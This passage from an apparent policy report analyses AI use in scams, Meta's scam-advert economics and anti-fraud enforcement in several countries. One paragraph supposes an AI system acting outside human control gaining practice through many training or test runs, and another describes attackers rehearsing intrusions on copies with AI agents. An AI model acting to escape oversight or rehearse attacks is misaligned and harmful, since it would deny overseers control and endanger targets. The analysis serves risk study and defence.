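AI developers can also ban scammers, but a banned scammer would probably open an account with another developer. The public evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on marketplaces.

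OpenAI has banned many scammers. Its *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria and used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and messages to victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian operation, which was running investment, romance, gambling and fake-police scams. An operation like that can adapt by moving staff to whichever scam is bringing in money, without changing its tools.

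OpenAI has also found people using several models. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning offender, a propaganda operation that was probably Russian, which used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. The operation combined tools for one job, which isn't the same as a fraudster replacing a tool after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeats that people may use different models at different stages of their work.

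It is hard to prove that scammers banned from one developer's model move to another's. The first developer can no longer see what they do, and the next sees a new customer with no history. Someone would have to match the two developers' records. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian operation after a lead from WhatsApp and later shared information with other companies, so such matching may sometimes be possible.

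There is better evidence that scammers consider the risk of detection when choosing models. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that bosses strictly forbade Chinese models because they feared government surveillance. Of the 34 people asked about AI, 30 described reaching ChatGPT through a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. People this careful would probably try another model or account after a ban.

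Many scammers may never be banned. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, which flagged none of them. Most of the messages were friendly chat, and the harm came weeks later. Scammers have no reason to change their messages if the filters already miss them.

### What AI adds to a scam

The most direct experimental evidence is still the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, in which volunteers were more likely to install an app for an AI partner than for a human one. They also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages and trusted it more on standard questionnaires (p = 0.007 for the overall score), and some described it as a good listener.

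The compliance result is based on few people. About ten installed the productivity app that the AI recommended, and four installed the puzzle app that the human recommended. Because the apps were different, some of the difference in installs may reflect which app people wanted. Ten of the 32 people who joined the main study also dropped out, for what the researchers say were unrelated reasons.

Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings, so we can't infer from the trial how much more money a gang would make by using an AI.

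The researchers also had to build software around the model so that the AI partner would text like a person, remember conversations from earlier days and sometimes text first. A gang could do the same, and some employ AI specialists, but it takes more skill than pasting messages into ChatGPT.

In the compounds, AI mostly helped people with work they were already doing. At least three-quarters of the insiders asked about AI described using it to swap faces in short video calls, as well as for help with writing and translation. Fewer than 35% described attempts at automation, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported an AI that handled the whole trust-building stage or the whole scam.

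OpenAI saw much the same thing. The Cambodian scam network in its 2025 report was using AI to do existing work faster and with fewer errors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, which used both a person prompting ChatGPT and an automated chatbot, a combination OpenAI called unusual.

Gressel and colleagues expected automation to become more common as models got cheaper and police raided more compounds, because a gang that runs on software has no building full of captive workers to raid. If they are right, a crackdown on compounds could push scammers towards AI.

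The reported growth in sales of AI tools to scammers is much more dramatic, but mostly because there was almost no such market in 2021. The Hacker News cites an estimate by Chainalysis, another blockchain-tracing company, that the crypto income of vendors selling AI services to scammers grew by 1,900% a year from 2021 to 2024, which is 20-fold each year and 8,000-fold over three years. Chainalysis put the 2024 income of all scam technology vendors at $375.9 million or more. Even if AI vendors had received that whole amount, their income in 2021 would have been only about $47,000.

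None of these sources measured how long scammers take to get around a defence with and without AI. An example with invented numbers shows why AI might speed them up less than people expect. Suppose a scammer needs two days to prepare five new adverts and eight days to find out which ones bring in money. If AI makes the preparation instant, each round only shrinks from ten days to eight, because the scammer still has to wait for victims to respond and for their money to arrive.

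AI could help scammers adapt mainly by letting them try more in each round, even if each round takes almost as long as before. For example, a scammer might test 50 adverts instead of five, in several languages.

### Many attempts and few attempts

Fraudsters learn quickly because each attempt takes little time or money and they soon see which ones pay. When an advert is rejected, they lose a little time and perhaps a domain name. Romance scams pay out slowly, but scammers still get early signs of who is worth pursuing, and they drop people who seldom reply or keep expressing doubts long before any money changes hands.

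Someone planning a single large attack gets much less feedback than a fraudster does. If the attack fails, they may be arrested, and the defenders may find the weakness and fix it. This is the main reason to doubt that the speed at which fraudsters adapt will carry over to larger risks.

Suppose that any new method has a 5% chance of getting past a defence, and that each attempt is independent. A scammer who tries 100 methods has a

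1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

chance of finding at least one that works. An attacker who can try only twice has a chance of 1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%. Both face an equally good defence, and neither is more skilled than the other. The scammer can also keep using the successful method on new victims until someone blocks it.

Now suppose that AI improves the methods, so that each has a 10% chance of working.

| | Chance with 5% per attempt | Chance with 10% per attempt |
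|---|---|---|
| Scammer, 100 attempts | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| Attacker, 2 attempts | 9.8% | 19% |

The better tool hardly changes the scammer's chance of succeeding at least once, but it saves time because the first success takes about 10 attempts on average instead of 20. It nearly doubles the chance of success for the attacker with two attempts.

Fraud could therefore lead people to overestimate or underestimate larger AI risks. People who see scammers get around every new defence may conclude that defences are useless, even though the same defences would stop most attackers who have only a couple of tries. AI could also be making each attempt much more effective without any obvious change in fraud, because scammers were already getting through.

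To learn about an attacker who has only two attempts, researchers would need to know how often a single scam attempt succeeds and whether AI is raising that rate. Loss totals don't show this because they also depend on the number of attempts and the amount each victim pays.

### Practising before the real attack

An attacker who gets only one real attempt may still get thousands of practice attempts. Someone who wants to break into a company can install the same software on their own computer and have AI agents attack it until one succeeds. This gives them the same quick feedback a scammer gets, without alerting the company.

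Practising on a copy helps more when the copy closely resembles the real target. In the example above, an attacker with one real attempt and no practice has a 5% chance of success. If the attacker first tries 100 methods on a copy, they will almost certainly find one that works there. If that method has a 50% chance of also working on the real target, the single real attempt succeeds about half the time. If the copy is poor and that chance is only 10%, practice raises the attacker's chance of success from 5% to only about 10%.

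Attackers can rehearse AI-assisted espionage and ransomware on nearly exact copies of the software they target, although an outsider can't easily reproduce a company's settings or the staff who watch for intruders. A biological attack is much harder to rehearse, because each practice attempt takes laboratory time and materials, and a simulation could miss problems that would arise in the lab. A propagandist could rehearse on AI-simulated voters, but real voters might react quite differently.

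An AI system acting outside human control might get practice without anyone arranging it. If developers train or test it many times in situations that resemble the real one, it could make thousands of attempts before the first one that matters. Whether it learns anything useful from them would again depend on how closely those situations match the real one, and on whether the developers notice and correct what it tries.

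Defenders can practise too, by using AI agents to attack their own systems, and they know exactly how those systems are configured. But they have to find and fix nearly every weakness, while an attacker needs only one. Some equipment also takes months to update, so a defender may find a weakness first and still not fix it in time.

Fraud is an especially poor place to look for evidence that AI agents are getting better at rehearsing attacks. Scammers have little reason to build a realistic copy of a victim to practise on, because contacting real people costs almost nothing and a failed message rarely gets anyone arrested. AI agents could therefore become very good at rehearsing attacks without scammers changing how they behave.

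## Why do platforms let scam adverts run?

A scammer can test 50 adverts at once only if an advertising company agrees to show them. For many investment scams that company is Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. An unusual amount is publicly known about Meta's reasons because the news agency Reuters obtained internal documents covering about four years. The resulting stories won a Pulitzer Prize and are collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

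### What Reuters found

In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for that year, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. The figure includes adverts for illegal casinos and banned medical products. Cavaglieri's *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads*, an article from the British consumer group Which?, mentions only scams in its headline.

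A narrower estimate covers only "higher risk" scam adverts, which show clear signs of fraud. Meta staff thought users saw 15 billion of these a day, and that they brought in about $7 billion a year. That is roughly $1.30 for every thousand times one was shown.

Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster, and Meta bans those it rates at 95% or more. Suspects below that level can keep advertising, but a "penalty bid" makes it more expensive for them to win Meta's auctions for advertising space. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for financial fraud, while some big spenders could get more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

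In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest adverts counted towards the cap, as did revenue lost by blocking scams. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts with "higher legal risk", so the team could have removed at most about 4% of that revenue before reaching the cap.

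Meta expected to pay penalties of up to $1 billion. In a document from November 2024, staff wrote that six months of revenue from the legally riskier adverts almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. But they also planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams and banned goods, from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

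Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that it could have moved faster. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned adverts' share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen again to about 16%. Rob Leathern, who once ran Meta's business integrity work, argues in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) that the company could lower these rates by dropping the advertising agencies with the worst records.

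### Meta's reply

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view" of the company's work on fraud. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower figure, but he declined to give it.

Stone also disputed Reuters' interpretation of several documents. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that Meta has no policy of acting only when forced. He said the China team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. He also said that in tests of the penalty bids, both scam reports and advertising revenue fell at least slightly, which would not be expected if the scheme were meant to make money from scammers.

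Meta's strongest evidence that scam adverts have declined is that user reports of them fell by 58% over 18 months. People may stop reporting if nothing happens, and in 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scammers' messages. Even so, users would have had to give up very quickly to explain a fall of more than half. Meta also removed 134 million pieces of scam advertising between January and early November 2025, but this is weaker evidence because the number would also rise if scammers submitted more.

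Meta told Cavaglieri that the leaked documents focus on its attempts to measure the problem and leave out much of what it did to address it. This is a reasonable complaint, because a company that never counted its scam adverts would have had no estimate to leak. But even if the true share of revenue were 5% instead of 10%, Meta would still have earned about $8 billion in 2024 from adverts that broke its rules, eight times the largest penalty it expected.

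### When removing an advertiser pays

Suppose a platform cares only about money and has to decide whether to ban a suspicious advertiser. The decision depends on five quantities:

- *q*, the probability that the advertiser is a fraudster
- *R*, what the platform would earn by keeping the advertiser
- *p*, the chance of a penalty if the platform keeps a fraudster
- *F*, the size of that penalty
- *C*, the extra cost of banning an honest advertiser, such as handling the complaint and losing future business

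If the platform keeps the advertiser, it can expect to make R − q × p × F. If it bans the advertiser, it can expect to lose (1 − q) × C. Banning is therefore the better choice when

q × p × F > R + (1 − q) × C,

which is the same as

q > (R + C) / (p × F + C).

As an invented example, suppose an advertiser would bring the platform $10,000, wrongly banning an honest advertiser would cost it a further $5,000, and the penalty for keeping a fraudulent one would be $100,000.

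| Chance of a penalty | How sure the platform must be before a ban pays |
|---|---|
| 5% | a ban never pays |
| 11% | 94% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 27% |

A platform loses money by banning a scam advertiser if the expected penalty for running the adverts is smaller than the revenue from them, even when it is certain that the advertiser is a criminal. Meta estimated that it earned $7 billion a year from higher-risk adverts alone and faced penalties of up to $1 billion.

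The real decision is less one-sided, partly because $7 billion overstates what Meta would lose. When Meta removes a scammer from an auction, another advertiser usually takes the space. If the scammer would have paid $10 and the next bidder pays $9, Meta loses only $1. Removing many bidders at once would lower prices more, but the remaining advertisers would still replace some of the lost revenue.

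Keeping scammers can also hurt a platform in ways other than fines. Leathern told Lazarus that adverts work less well for every advertiser once people stop trusting them. Meta warns its investors that removing illicit adverts reduces its revenue, yet it still removes a great many of them, which it would have little reason to do if it cared only about this year's fines.

A penalty affects whether a platform removes scam adverts only if removing them would reduce the penalty. Meta staff regarded fines for scam adverts as certain. If Meta would owe the same $1 billion whether or not it removed a few more scammers, the fine gave it no reason to remove them.

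According to Meta staff, Taiwan's regulators threatened to fine the company $180,000 for every scam advert from an advertiser whose identity it had not verified. To earn that much at $1.30 per thousand views, an advert would have to appear about 140 million times, or about six times for each of Taiwan's 23 million people. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to verify its advertisers. Taiwan then fined it only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations.

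Complying cost Meta little, because its software showed many of the blocked adverts to people in other countries instead. Meta staff noted that the harm would move with the revenue. This displaced the fraud to new victims without the scammers having to do anything.

Verifying every advertiser in the world would be far more expensive. Meta staff put the cost at about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue (about $7.9 billion in 2024). The only legal risk of that size in the documents was a possible change in European and British law that would make Meta liable for its users' scam losses. Staff thought this could cost up to $9.3 billion.

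### What a 95% threshold does

Any threshold for banning advertisers trades missed fraud against false bans. Suppose a platform's software accurately rates 200 of 1,000 suspicious advertisers as 97% likely to be fraudsters, 300 as 80% likely and 500 as 40% likely.

| The platform bans advertisers rated at | Fraudsters banned | Fraudsters who stay | Honest advertisers banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 194 | 440 | 6 |
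| 75% or more | 434 | 200 | 66 |
| 35% or more | 634 | 0 | 366 |

The 95% threshold protects honest advertisers very well but leaves more than two-thirds of the fraudsters on the platform. Lowering it to 75% would remove another 240 fraudsters but also 60 more honest advertisers. Lowering it to 35% would ban more honest advertisers than fraudsters among the last group banned.

Among 20 advertisers rated exactly 95% likely to be fraudulent, 19 are fraudsters and one is honest. A company that sets its ban threshold at 95% therefore treats one wrongful ban as being as bad as letting 19 fraudsters stay. That may make sense for the company, which gets complaints from the honest advertiser and revenue from the fraudsters, but it makes less sense once victims' losses are counted. If each fraudster took $50,000 from victims and each wrongly banned advertiser lost $10,000, a threshold of about 17%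 would minimise total losses.

Meta needn't permanently ban everyone it thinks has a one-in-six chance of being a criminal. A platform can hold an advert until someone reviews it, or ask the advertiser for proof of identity. An honest business loses much less from a day's delay than from a ban. One verification company quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser for identity checks. These checks aren't perfect, though, and consultants hired by Meta found that fraudulent advertisers in China were using AI to make fake documents.

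Penalty bids, Meta's own intermediate measure, may well reduce the number of scam adverts. But a higher price drives out the least profitable scammers first, so those who remain are likely to be the ones who take the most money from each victim.

A stricter threshold also wouldn't catch scams that the rules don't cover. In 2024, police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta staff judged that only 23% broke its policies. The following April, staff found $250,000 worth of crypto scam adverts from an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister, the same office that scammers impersonated in the Ontario case. One employee wrote that current policies "would not flag this account". Stone said that Meta removed the adverts for other reasons.

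### Whether lawsuits can change the calculation

In June 2025, 42 American attorneys general wrote to Meta asking it to act against investment scams, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *42 State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Meta to Take Action*. That December, the attorney general of the U.S. Virgin Islands became the first attorney general to sue Meta over scams on its platforms, according to the territory's Department of Justice in *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*.

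In May 2026, Santa Clara County in California also sued Meta. BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta's Role* (2026), an announcement from one of the county's law firms, alleges that Meta knowingly profits from billions of scam adverts.

On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam adverts. It alleges that Meta let the adverts run because they made money, while telling the public it was working hard to stop them. The state also accuses Meta of using its data on users to help advertisers reach the people most likely to respond to scams (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). One advert in the complaint promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta,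 alleging it profits from scam ads*.

Meta calls the suit "unfounded" and says it will fight it. Horwitz and Paul (2026) report in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that Stone accused the attorney general of refusing to discuss how Meta protects people in the state. He said that in the past year Meta had removed more than 159 million scam adverts, expanded advertiser verification and introduced new warnings for users.

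No court has ruled on Rhode Island's allegations. They draw on the documents that Reuters described, so the lawsuit doesn't yet add much independent evidence about what Meta knew. That could change if the case goes far enough for the state's lawyers to demand documents from Meta.

According to Horwitz and Paul, Rhode Island is asking the court to fine Meta separately for every breach of state law, make it repay consumers and take away what it earned from the scam adverts. If the state won all of this, keeping scammers would become much less profitable, because the amount Meta owed would grow with the number of adverts. The day before Rhode Island sued, a state judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a case about user data privacy. That case concerned different conduct, but after it, assuming that penalties for scam adverts will not exceed $1 billion looks less safe than it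 did in 2024.

The main legal obstacle to suing platforms over scam adverts is Section 230, a 1996 US law that generally protects them from liability for what other people post. A federal judge in Baltimore relied on it to dismiss a case over fraudulent Facebook adverts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that it also protected Google in a case about fake crypto apps in its app store, which a judge dismissed while allowing the plaintiffs to try again.

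Section 230 lowers the chance that a platform is penalised for scam adverts. In the invented example above, cutting that chance from 20% to 10% would raise how certain the platform must be of fraud before a ban makes financial sense, from 60% to 100%.

Section 230's protection may be weaker when a platform's own AI helps make the advert. In Bouck, a California judge held that Section 230 did not protect Meta, because Meta's AI tools had generated the images and text. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the case later failed for separate reasons under securities law, so the ruling never led to a penalty.

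Horwitz saw how such a tool works when he placed test adverts for an imaginary investment paying 10% a week. Meta's software offered ten AI-generated alternatives, one of which began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised a steady income from a "proven system". Meta suggested running all of them and spending more on whichever did best, but Horwitz declined.

### Do AI developers face the same incentives?

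Most AI developers earn their money from general use, and scammers probably account for a tiny share of that revenue. This makes R very small in the formula above, so banning a known scammer pays even if the chance of a penalty is low. Meta's documents are therefore a poor guide to how an AI developer will treat a customer it has caught committing fraud. Consistent with this, OpenAI has been willing to ban scammers and publish reports about them.

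The incentives are more alike when a safeguard affects every customer. An identity check or a stricter filter annoys honest users and may send some of them to a competitor, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never be customers. Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality.

If a safeguard would cost a developer $10 million a year in lost sales and prevent $100 million of harm, it is clearly worth having for society. But if lawsuits and bad publicity would make the developer bear only 5% of the harm, the safeguard would save the developer $5 million, half of what it costs. A developer interested only in profit would adopt the safeguard only if it expected to bear more than 10% of the harm.

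Companies that sell voice cloning offer a small test of this reasoning, because they don't depend on income from fraud. Their customers use the software for things like narration and audio editing. In 2025, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tried to clone a voice with products from six of these companies. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four of the six did not take basic steps to stop people cloning a voice without permission.

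ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked testers to confirm, by ticking a box or making a similar statement, that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got past this by playing an existing recording from a computer, NBC Miami reported. Descript had the best check, requiring a recording of the person reading a specific consent statement, which is hard to fake without another cloning service.

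Scammers could avoid Descript's check by using other services. A scammer could also clone someone's voice at a company that only asks users to tick a box, make the clone read Descript's consent statement, and upload the recording to Descript. In practice, the scammer would probably just stay with the first company. Descript therefore pays for a check that annoys its honest customers, while its competitors' weaker checks remove much of the benefit to the public.

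The test shows that safeguards can be weak even at companies that don't depend on fraud for revenue, but it doesn't show that they are weak because other people bear the losses. Some of these companies may have thought a tick box was enough for the risk, and the reported losses from calls in a relative's cloned voice are fairly small. Descript faced much the same incentives as the others and still chose a stronger check, so managers have some freedom in how they respond to those incentives.

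ElevenLabs now puts invisible watermarks in its audio using Google's SynthID system, as Sood (2026) reports in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*. A watermark can help a platform or an investigator identify a fake, but only after someone has cloned the voice. A grandmother who gets a call from her supposed grandson is unlikely to check for one. Watermarking is also easier for the company than a strict consent check, because honest customers don't have to do anything.

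For larger risks, the gap between a company's losses and everyone else's could be wider, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Even if every victim sued and won, a developer worth $100 billion would bear at most 10% of the cost of $1 trillion in damage, and at most 1% of $10 trillion. Fear of liability therefore adds less and less caution as the possible harm grows beyond what the company could pay. The people running the company might still be careful, since a catastrophe could harm them too, and OpenAI did shelve one model and pause work on others in 2026 over safety concerns.

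## How slow is enforcement, and what has worked?

Even a large fine that arrives years later gives a platform little reason to hurry. In Europe, the biggest case about scam adverts has run for 31 months without a binding decision.

### The EU's case against Meta

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, which enforces the law, opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and on 3 December 2026 announced preliminary findings about scam adverts. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, shown billions of times in the EU.

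The Commission's first complaint is that Meta never properly assessed how likely or how serious the danger was, and paid too little attention in particular to adverts that use AI to make a public figure seem to have grown rich from an investment. The second is that Meta's countermeasures were weak, because it failed to detect fake accounts that posted scam adverts in bulk, often automatically, and gave users poor tools for reporting them.

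Meta had identified the problem in its annual risk reports, but according to the Commission, the risk stayed largely unchanged through the first four, a span of at least three years. The law's requirement that Meta report the risk every year wasn't enough to reduce it.

Before any fine, Meta can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission has to consult a board of national regulators. The Commission can then issue a non-compliance decision, with a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide annual revenue. That revenue passed $200 billion in 2025, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), so the maximum fine is more than $12 billion. Meta's staff had expected penalties of at most $1 billion.

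Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. It repeated its figure for removed adverts and said it had also removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year.

The enforcement lag is already longer than 31 months, because scam adverts were public knowledge before the Commission opened its case. But the proceedings also cover other complaints about Meta, so investigators did not spend the whole period on scams.

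### Twelve cases in two years

The FTC's Impersonation Rule also dates from April 2024. It lets the agency sue scammers who pose as businesses or government bodies, seek civil penalties and get money back for victims. In about two years, the FTC brought a dozen cases under the rule and obtained over $70 million for consumers. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025.

That comparison is a little unfair, since the $3.5 billion includes losses to impostors the rule doesn't cover, such as fake relatives. Reported losses to business and government impostors totaled about $3.6 billion over 2024 and 2025, and $70 million is about 2% of that. The $70 million also leaves out the additional money that schemes would have taken if the FTC's cases hadn't stopped them.

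The agency was also slow to put the rule in place. Imposter scams have been the most reported type of fraud for five years in a row, according to Quartz (2026), so they had topped the list for about three years when the rule took effect.

The six defendants the FTC listed in June 2026 were accused of schemes involving taxes, health insurance, debts or money-making offers. They had company names, and the agency could find and sue them. None of the descriptions mentions a fake security alert from a bank, although the FTC counts scams that begin this way among the costliest. A gang running such scams from abroad is much harder to sue.

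### Where the time goes

Enforcement is slow partly because the money crosses borders. In the Morocoin case, for example, some of it allegedly went straight to Asia. Each border means another request to another police force or bank, while the criminals can move the money again in minutes. Recovery is poor even within one country. UK banks got back only 16% of the money in the scam claims they had to refund, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

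Victims also report late or not at all. The same evaluation cites a survey in which only half of UK victims asked their bank for a refund, and data from a claims company suggesting that people take up to 18 months on average to report an investment scam. An investigation that starts when a typical victim complains therefore begins long after the fraud.

The burden of proof also slows enforcement. To fine Meta, the Commission has to show that the company's efforts to stop scam adverts were not reasonable, proportionate and effective. Showing that the adverts ran is not enough, and Meta has a right to contest each point. These protections exist for good reasons, but they take time, and Meta loses nothing by taking all the time they allow.

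Australia's Labor Party promised new industry codes on scams in November 2021. Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, after Labor had come to power. Most of the framework's duties start on 31 March 2027, more than five years after the promise.

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO, 2026) reported that the Treasury had completed 60 of 163 preparatory tasks by March 2026. Another 15 had major delays and 16 had minor ones. The plan had been to have the codes in force by the end of June 2026.

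Funding was part of the problem. The Treasury was relying on a new anti-scam centre to help design the rules for sharing intelligence, but the centre's funding was due to run out in June 2026, and the auditors found no contingency plan. The complaints body had not received its full grant.

Responsibility was also split among three regulators, one for banks, one for phone companies and one for digital platforms, and each needed rules that were compatible with the others'. The Treasury warned that a late telecoms code could make it harder to compensate victims.

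### Making UK banks pay

The UK instead made banks refund victims, even when the banks had done nothing wrong. The rule covers authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the scammer persuades the victim to send the money. Since 7 October 2024, victims have been able to get back up to £85,000 per claim, with the victim's bank and the receiving bank each paying half. Before that, some banks refunded victims under a voluntary code and others mostly didn't.

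Refunds are fast because nobody has to prove fault. Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026).

The regulator also compares a refund rate of 88% with the 61% that the banking industry reported for 2024. The comparison is misleading because the 88% leaves out claims that banks judged ineligible. Frontier Economics counted refunds the same way before and after, and found that they rose from 54% to 65% of losses.

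The institutional claim depends more on whether banks also prevented more fraud. The evaluators compared the first year under the rule with 2023, dating each scam by when it happened. The monthly value of scams was 21% lower, a fall of about £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but rose again in mid-2025, mostly because of small purchase scams.

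### Why another count shows losses rising

Banking industry figures seem to contradict this, since APP losses rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, as Seers reported for Reuters. But many of the scams in that total happened before the rule existed, because UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the source of the figure, counts a scam in the year when the bank closed the claim.

Investment scams account for most of the increase. Losses to these scams rose by 40% to £221.5 million, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026). The percentages imply that all APP losses rose by about £92 million, and that investment scams made up about £63 million of that, or roughly two-thirds. Other APP losses still rose by about 9%. Some of that rise was in payments sent abroad or made from business accounts, which the rule mostly doesn't cover.

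The delay in reporting also weakens the good news. To compare like with like, the evaluators counted only scams that victims reported within six months. This leaves out many investment scams, the type that deepfake adverts usually promote, so nobody yet knows whether the rule reduced investment scams.

### Did the rule cause the fall?

The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. The best evidence that it mattered is that scam rates fell most where they had been highest. At the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their payments, the rate fell by between 52% and 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest fall was 23%.

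Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, because the worst firms in any year include a few that were unlucky and tend to do better the next year. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the worst firms' rates had been 25 to 40 times those of the best.

The banks' own explanations support this. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code told the evaluators that its chief executive ordered a review of its fraud controls because of the new costs. It then began holding risky payments, built new detection models and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Banks that already refunded most victims changed less, but several did more to find accounts that received stolen money, because they now had to pay for fraud involving those accounts too.

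Publicity had much less effect. From October 2023, the regulator published figures showing how well large banks handled APP fraud. Banks compared themselves with competitors but generally didn't see the figures as a main reason to invest in prevention, and there was no clear sign that customers left the worst performers. Meta's annual risk reports had a similar weakness, because reporting a loss costs a company much less than paying for it.

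The evaluators found no evidence that refunds made customers careless. Only 24% of customers in an early 2025 survey knew about the policy, so few would have had the chance to change their behaviour.

A bigger concern is that the rule may have pushed scammers toward other kinds of payment. Losses on payments sent abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Most interviewees thought scammers were changing their methods to get around the rule. Payments to crypto exchanges also rose, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, and the main estimate already includes many of them.

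If the whole £39 million rise in foreign payments was displacement, the net fall in fraud would be about £34 million a year instead of £73 million. That would be less than the £44 million to £56 million a year that the rule costs banks in prevention and administration. This is the most pessimistic assumption about displacement. Fraud might also have grown without the rule, partly because of AI, in which case the true benefit would be larger than the measured one.

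Splitting the refund between the two banks also creates a small externality, because a check by one bank saves the other money. If a check costs £60 and prevents a loss of £100, a bank that pays half the refund saves only £50. It would lose £10 by running the check, even though the two banks together would gain £40.

Platforms and phone companies don't have to refund anyone under the rule. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports that 66% of APP fraud cases begin online and another 17% through telecoms, and complains that banks are the only sector that has to pay. It wants other sectors to share the cost, but its figures are consistent with the complaint. Losses to fake invoices and impersonation fell to record lows in 2025, while purchase, investment and romance scams, which often start online, reached record highs.

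Platforms could probably catch more fraudulent adverts if other organisations shared intelligence with them. In a trial where UK Finance did this with a major platform, detection of these adverts improved by 30%.

### Australia's losses fell before the law applied

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026), Australia's framework will require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Companies that don't will face penalties of up to A$50 million per breach, and victims will have a right to sue. The government has also proposed automatic compensation for losses under A$3,000, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026).

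Reported scam losses in Australia peaked at A$3.1 billion in 2022, then fell to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024, according to Scamwatch's *Targeting scams report*. In 2025 they rose 7.8% to A$2.18 billion, still 29.7% below the peak, according to *Continued action critical to combat fraud* by the ACCC, the competition regulator.

The framework's duties can't have caused the fall, because they don't start until 2027. Companies may have acted early because they expected the law. The anti-scam centre, which opened in July 2023, may also have contributed, as may better blocking and monitoring by phone companies and banks. Some of the fall may not be real, since the centre lists fatigue with reporting as a possible reason for fewer reports.

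Losses may have started falling again in 2026. In the first quarter, losses reported through one channel were 17% lower than a year earlier, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down* (2026). This, too, was before the duties applied. Consumer advocates quoted in the Financial Rights Legal Centre's *Wrong direction* had complained that the law was "gathering dust" while losses rose. They are right about the delay, but the earlier fall shows that losses can drop a long way without the law.

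ANAO found that the Treasury had no plan to collect benchmark data and no arrangements for evaluating the framework. If losses fall after March 2027, it may be impossible to tell whether the law caused the drop. UK researchers could reach firmer conclusions because they had each bank's figures from before and after the rule.

### Narrower rules in Singapore and the EU

Under Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, a bank that fails to meet set standards against phishing bears the victim's loss. If the bank met those standards but the phone company failed in its own duties, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss.

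Singapore's framework gives companies a clear list to follow but little financial reason to do more than the list requires. A UK bank, by contrast, saves money whenever it stops a scam, including by methods the regulator never thought of. Singapore's framework also excludes payments that victims knowingly authorised, so someone who sent money to a fake investment platform would get nothing from it.

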